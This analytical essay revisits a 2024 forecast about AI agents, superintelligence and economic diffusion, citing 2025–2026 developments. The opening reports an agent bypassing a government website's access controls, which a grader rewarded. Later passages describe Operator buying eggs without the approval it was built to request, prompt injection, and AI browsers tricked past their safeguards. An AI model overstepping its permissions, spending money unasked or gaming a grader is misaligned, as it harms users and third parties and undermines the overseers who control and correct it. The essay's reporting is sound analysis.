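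A model's tendency to break rules to reach a goal is a harder problem, and training can make it worse. One agent bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital-bed data, and the automated grader marked some of its responses as correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

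In the post's defence, all six cases OpenAI published that month arose in training or evaluation, not in products people had bought. The 19 known cases among billions of runs may also mean that such behaviour is very rare. But OpenAI found many of these cases late, so the true number is probably higher, and "containable" would have been a safer word than "fixable".

### When to interrupt

An assistant booking a flight saves the user little effort if it asks about every step, but it may buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day if it never asks. Ideally, it would ask whenever the expected loss from a mistake outweighs the inconvenience of the interruption. If there is a 2% chance that the date is wrong on a $600 ticket, the expected loss is $12, which easily justifies a question that takes half a minute. If there is a 20% chance that the user would pay a dollar to change seats, the expected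 loss is only 20 cents, so the assistant should choose a seat without asking.

Asking users to confirm actions when the assistant is unsure depends on the assistant recognizing how likely it is to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are better at this, but a model misled by a prompt injection may not detect any reason to ask. Users also get tired of approving requests and stop reading them. Supervision is even harder by voice, because people can scan an itinerary on a screen much faster than they can listen to one.

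In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to get the user's approval before a purchase. A confirmation step is only as reliable as the model that triggers it, unless the developer enforces the step with ordinary software outside the model.

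OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT in July 2025 and released a browser, Atlas, that October. It had also started to let people in the US buy some products inside ChatGPT, but in March 2026 it left payment to the merchants' own checkouts and concentrated on helping people find products. Having the assistant search and the person pay is close to what the post's reasoning would suggest, although merchants had their own reasons to want control of the sale. AI browsers have remained open to manipulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported that the security company LayerX had got several of them, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their safeguards.

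Narayanan and Kapoor saw much of generative AI's potential in spoken assistants, such as glasses that would translate a foreign sign unasked when they detected the wearer staring at it. EssilorLuxottica, which makes smart glasses with Meta, reported selling more than seven million pairs in 2025. These glasses can translate signs and speech, but the wearer usually has to ask, and many people buy them for the camera and speakers. Sales are therefore weak evidence about the harder part of the idea, building an assistant that can detect when to offer help unasked.

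### Apple's slower approach

The post's guess that Apple would force Google and Microsoft to be more careful has proved wrong. In June 2024 Apple showed a version of Siri that would use personal information and act across apps, but in March 2025 it postponed the release. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, later explained that this version had not worked reliably enough. Apple's slower pace did not prevent embarrassing mistakes either. In January 2025 it suspended AI summaries of news alerts after they had attributed false headlines to the BBC and others. A year later Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models, including those for Siri, on Google's Gemini models.

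Microsoft became more careful with Recall, but under pressure from security researchers and users. Apple's delay is better evidence for the post's main argument than for its guess about competition. Apple controls the device, the operating system and the assistant, and still could not turn a convincing demonstration into a product on schedule.

### Barriers and accepted risks

The difficulty of supervising assistants appears to have slowed them the most, at least where they spend money. This is hard to separate from unreliability, because an assistant that always bought the right ticket would need very little supervision. Privacy concerns delayed Microsoft's Recall by about ten months and led the company to make it optional, and the University of Pennsylvania's security office urged the university's administrators to disable it. People reacted less strongly to companies training models on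 their chats, which suggests that they object more to software that constantly records their screens.

Companies and users have mostly accepted the risk of prompt injection. Google offers Gemini in its email and documents while stating that the problem has no final solution, and OpenAI and Perplexity sell browsers that read whatever the web contains. Irarrázaval worried about the security of personal assistants, used them anyway, and worried less after the challenge. Using them is reasonable for someone who understands the danger and risks only their own files. But the risk can also fall on people who have not agreed to it, such as the contacts whose messages are in an assistant's inbox. Services Australia, which ran the Medicare portal, had not agreed to it either.

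## How fast AI spread, and whether the companies gave up on superintelligence

Few people have an AI assistant that books their holidays, but AI companies have found many other products to sell. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $100 billion, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The figure was a few billion when Narayanan and Kapoor published their post. In May 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, to run its applications.

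The companies did not give up on superintelligence, however. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future," he added. He later said that hiring Simo would let him concentrate on research, computing and safety.

The post had treated Meta and Microsoft as product companies, but both later turned toward superintelligence, contrary to its title. Meta gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team that November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would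 rise as companies showed their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but a company that had given up on building it would not need such limits.

Narayanan now describes the industry similarly. Unger and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that Silicon Valley's dominant programme is almost entirely about automating human labour, and that AGI would complete it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, describes the leading labs' stated goal as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes AI better.

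The 2024 title was right that the companies were starting to take products seriously. As a description of what they wanted, it was wrong.

### Coding agents as researchers

Coding agents make the contrast between "creating gods" and "building products" look false. Anthropic sells Claude Code to other firms, and its own researchers use the same kind of agent to build the next model. A better product therefore helps fund research and speeds it up.

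The best evidence on the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement, based on an index of many benchmarks, as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

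METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is working at twice its old speed, that would put its speed without AI at about 1.2 times the old one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but researchers also need computation for experiments. Tadepalli assumes that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45, so doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. But Tadepalli expects Anthropic to have bought more computation because AI had made its researchers more productive, so AI may also be partly responsible for the acceleration that came from the extra computation.

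Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep other developers from benefiting.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the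 policy's early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

This is not yet full self-improvement. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". But a doubling undermines the idea that a company building products is giving up on superintelligence.

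### Were the capability forecasts sloppy?

Narayanan and Kapoor began their 2024 argument by saying that people who predicted rapid gains in capability were extrapolating carelessly. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and in October 2026 he checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. His comparison includes superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

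| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming problems | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

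Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most other forecasters. The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem around 2054. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Of the groups Todd compared, only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

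Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. But it also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points.

Todd explains his own errors by saying that progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster trend didn't last. Extending the faster trend would have worked better. For two years, then, Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about extrapolation was misleading.

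Todd's results favour Narayanan and Kapoor on social effects. He and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he says there have been none.

### Using AI and reorganising around it

Whether AI has spread quickly depends on how we measure it. Measured by the number of people using it, AI has spread very fast. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), up from 100 million in 2023. A forecast that widespread use would take a decade would have failed almost immediately.

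Narayanan and Kapoor had a different standard in mind, which they explained in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They separated four stages: invention (new AI methods), innovation (products), adoption (the decision to use them) and diffusion (their spread through the economy). The five barriers in the 2024 post mostly concern innovation, and its claim about a decade mostly concerns diffusion. They also argued that counting users exaggerates AI's effects. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

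Scott Alexander, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), objected that people were already using AI at work, even in fields such as medicine, without waiting for their institutions to adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that AI feels different because a company can release a new model to everyone at once. People get the tool sooner, but they and their organisations still need just as long to change how they work.

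Surveys of firms support this reply. In McKinsey's *The state of AI* (March 2025), 21% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said they had fundamentally redesigned at least some of their work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives may not know how their staff use AI, but they would probably know if they had reorganised the company around it.

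Software is the hardest case for the view that AI spreads slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that reorganisation had not really started even in software. He divided the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering software that someone can answer for. He estimated that AI mainly speeds up the second part, which was perhaps a third of the work. If so, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. He compared this with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power, and it took 40 years to redesign factories around it.

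Both arguments have gaps. Many of those factories needed new buildings and machines, while a new software firm can organise around AI agents from the start. At Anthropic, AI seems to have sped up research as well as coding, which suggests that reorganisation has started in at least one industry. But an AI company has unusual staff and knows its own tools better than any customer does, so it is a poor guide to how fast a hospital or an insurer will change.

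### Productivity and jobs

It is hard to find any effect of AI in national statistics, the strictest standard. In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that AI's benefits were starting to appear. But one good year is weak evidence, since productivity also jumped in 2020, when the pandemic eliminated many low-paid jobs.

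Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 at 5.7%. If those tasks take up the same share of working time, and AI cuts that time by a quarter, it saves about 1.4% of all working time. That is roughly half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT appeared. This would be worth a great deal of money, but ordinary ups and downs in productivity could easily hide it.

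The evidence on young workers is mixed:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.
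- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because hiring changes before headcount does. If a firm normally replaces 10% of its staff each year and cuts hiring by a fifth, its headcount falls by only 2% in the first year. The Canadian result is still a reason for caution about the other two, because in late 2022 interest rates were also rising and technology firms were shedding staff they had taken on during the pandemic. An effect on young people in certain jobs is plausible and may be serious for them, but few people would call it massive for the economy.

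Narayanan and Kapoor's "not a year or two" had therefore clearly held by its deadline of August 2026 if it meant effects on national productivity or employment, and fairly clearly if it meant reorganised firms. Their "a decade or more" can't be confirmed before 2034. Large effects in 2028 or 2029 would refute it, and the absence of such effects in the first two years is little evidence that they won't occur by then.

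### Revenue and commitments

In their 2024 post, Narayanan and Kapoor also asked whether AI would earn enough to justify what companies were spending on it. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 gives a partial answer. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the second quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

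These are the results of a company with product-market fit. Customers are paying almost enough to cover its running costs, including much of its research. But Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. When Narayanan and Kapoor were writing, Goldman Sachs expected the whole industry to spend a trillion dollars, only a little more than that.

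At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need 13 years of revenue to cover the commitments. If its annual revenue doubled every year, three years would be enough, though it would also have other bills to pay. Growth had slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is still very fast. The companies have shown that people will pay for AI, and have since made a much larger bet that many more people will.

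### Recursive self-improvement and the "growing chasm"

Narayanan and Kapoor later developed the theory behind the forecast and lengthened its timescale from "a decade or more" to "the timescale of decades" in their 2025 essay. In the July 2026 talk, Narayanan added that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor take that possibility seriously but doubt it is close. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a verifier and on open-ended ones.

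Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The original papers weren't public at the time, so the agents could not look up the answers. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

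The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too early, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. They used less than half of their budgets for model use, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software, most of the same problems appeared.

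Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own answers to the question and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They also disclosed that some of the core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was imminent. Still, the papers seem poor enough that a blind reviewer would have rejected them too.

The claim that the gap is "growing" has less support, because this study measured the gap only once, with models that are no longer the best. Kinniment and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but that doesn't show whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly, which would show how the gap is changing.

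The rejected papers are also compatible with the acceleration at Anthropic. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at the frontier is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score. If most of it is improving known scores, AI could speed up AI research enormously before it could write a good paper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report this way. He sees no clear bottleneck and says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

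### Can anything refute it?

A critic could now say that Narayanan and Kapoor have protected themselves against every outcome. They were right if the economy changes slowly, and if it changes quickly because AI has learned to improve itself, that is the discontinuity they made an exception for. Their opponents fear that discontinuity, so a forecast that excludes it doesn't contradict their view, and they never claimed that today's chatbots would transform the economy in two years. Narayanan and Kapoor nearly conceded this in their 2025 guide, where they called their thesis "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological.

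Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that the thesis explains causes and doesn't predict any particular impact. They argued that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, so society has many chances to influence the result as AI moves from the laboratory into the economy. They consider this claim weak because most people already accept it without noticing. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but not of the 2024 forecast, which did specify an impact and a date.

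Narayanan gave a better answer in his talk, because there he also took a position on the exceptional case. He said that a company might achieve recursive self-improvement within a year, and that this would still not suddenly put everyone out of work. A new medicine would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years, and professions would still have rules and unwritten knowledge that no laboratory can supply. If he is right about this, he hardly needs the proviso. Events could also refute this claim, and if Mowshowitz's extrapolation is even roughly correct, they will test it well before 2034.
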